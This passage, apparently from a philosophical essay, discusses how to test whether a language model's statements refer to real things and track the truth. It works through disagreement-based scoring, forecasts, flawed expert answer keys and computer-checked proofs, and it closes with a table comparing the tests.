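Suppose she does this with 200 yes-or-no questions. She and the model agree on 160, and 150 of those shared answers are right. Of the 40 questions they disagree on, the model is right on 30 and she is right on 10. The model therefore got 180 right and she got 160. If she had marked it against her own answers, she would have scored it 160 out of 200 and counted 30 of its correct answers as mistakes. She would also not have found the 10 questions they both got wrong.

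A model that reports only what she would believe would get 160 right, the same as her. But a model that imitates the average opinion of many people could beat her, because people's individual mistakes partly cancel out. To rule out that kind of imitation, she would need to compare the model with a group of people as well as with herself.

Forecasts make a useful test because the outcome can't have been in the training text. The outcome also can't have caused the forecast, since it hasn't happened yet. But heavy rain in the hills on Wednesday can cause both a forecast of high water on Friday and the high water itself. The forecast tracks the river if less rain would have led to a lower forecast. A single correct forecast can't show this, and neither can a long record if the outcome rarely varies. If a river floods once in a century, a program that prints "no flood" every day will nearly always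 be right.

### Wrong answer keys and checked proofs

Even answers that experts have prepared carefully can be wrong. Suppose physicists work through 50 difficult calculations and then give the same calculations to a model. Five of its answers differ from theirs. When the physicists recheck those five, they find that the model was right in four cases.

An interpreter who aimed for agreement would have taken those four answers as the model's mistakes. To be charitable, she might instead have looked for an unusual meaning of its symbols that made it agree with the experts. Either way, she would have missed that the model was right and the experts were wrong. To find that out, she would have had to check the answers against the physics.

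But people usually recheck a solution only when something conflicts with it, so even a corrected answer key can contain errors that the model also makes.

Computer-checked proofs largely avoid this problem. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It would accept a valid proof even if every mathematician believed the theorem was false. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but after that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

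A proof does not show that the model has been in causal contact with anything. A key in front of a camera changes the image, but the number 7 doesn't cause anything. Tracking doesn't apply either, because nobody could secretly change whether 7 is prime and see whether the model's answer changed.

A valid proof also doesn't settle what its words refer to. "Every number has a next number" is true of the counting numbers, and it is still true if "number" refers only to even numbers and "next" means two higher. If we reinterpret addition and multiplication to match, the rest of arithmetic stays true too.

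The same limit applies when a proof concerns physical things. A checker can confirm that if the key is in the box, and everything in the box is in the kitchen, then the key is in the kitchen. Only someone or something in contact with the key can find out whether it is in the box.

### What each test bears on

| Test | Reference | Truth | Tracking | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's typed conversation | Shows that words fit together as in ordinary use | Only as far as the interrogator knows the answers | No | Can't reveal it |
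| Davidson: watching the system among shared objects | Good evidence for objects that both can detect | Tests simple statements about those objects | Yes, if the objects change | Can reveal it when someone examines the object again |
| Lederman and Mahowald: new names | Some evidence, stronger for the picture | Only if the reader checks the facts | No | The guess about the person relies on shared beliefs |
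| Quigley and Maynard: audit | Tests agreement with declared meanings | Only if the declared standard is right | Partly, through changes to the system and its surroundings | Misses errors in the auditor's standard |
| Rhee: referential profiles | Shows that a word's use matches people's use | No | No | Can't reveal it |
| Zeng and colleagues: finding baskets | Good evidence for pictures that both can see | No, since a false description can work | Only whether choices follow the pictures | Copies of one model may succeed because of it |
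| Moving the key in secret | Supports reference to the key if several sensors give the same result | Tests reports of the key's location | Yes | Reveals it for the key's location |
| Forecasts and later measurements | Little | Yes | Yes, if outcomes vary enough | Reveals questions that both got wrong |
| Rechecking an expert answer key | No | Yes, for what follows from the stated problem | No | Likely to reveal errors only where answers differ |
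| Computer-checked proof | No | Yes, given the axioms | Doesn't apply | Rules it out, except in how people state the theorem |
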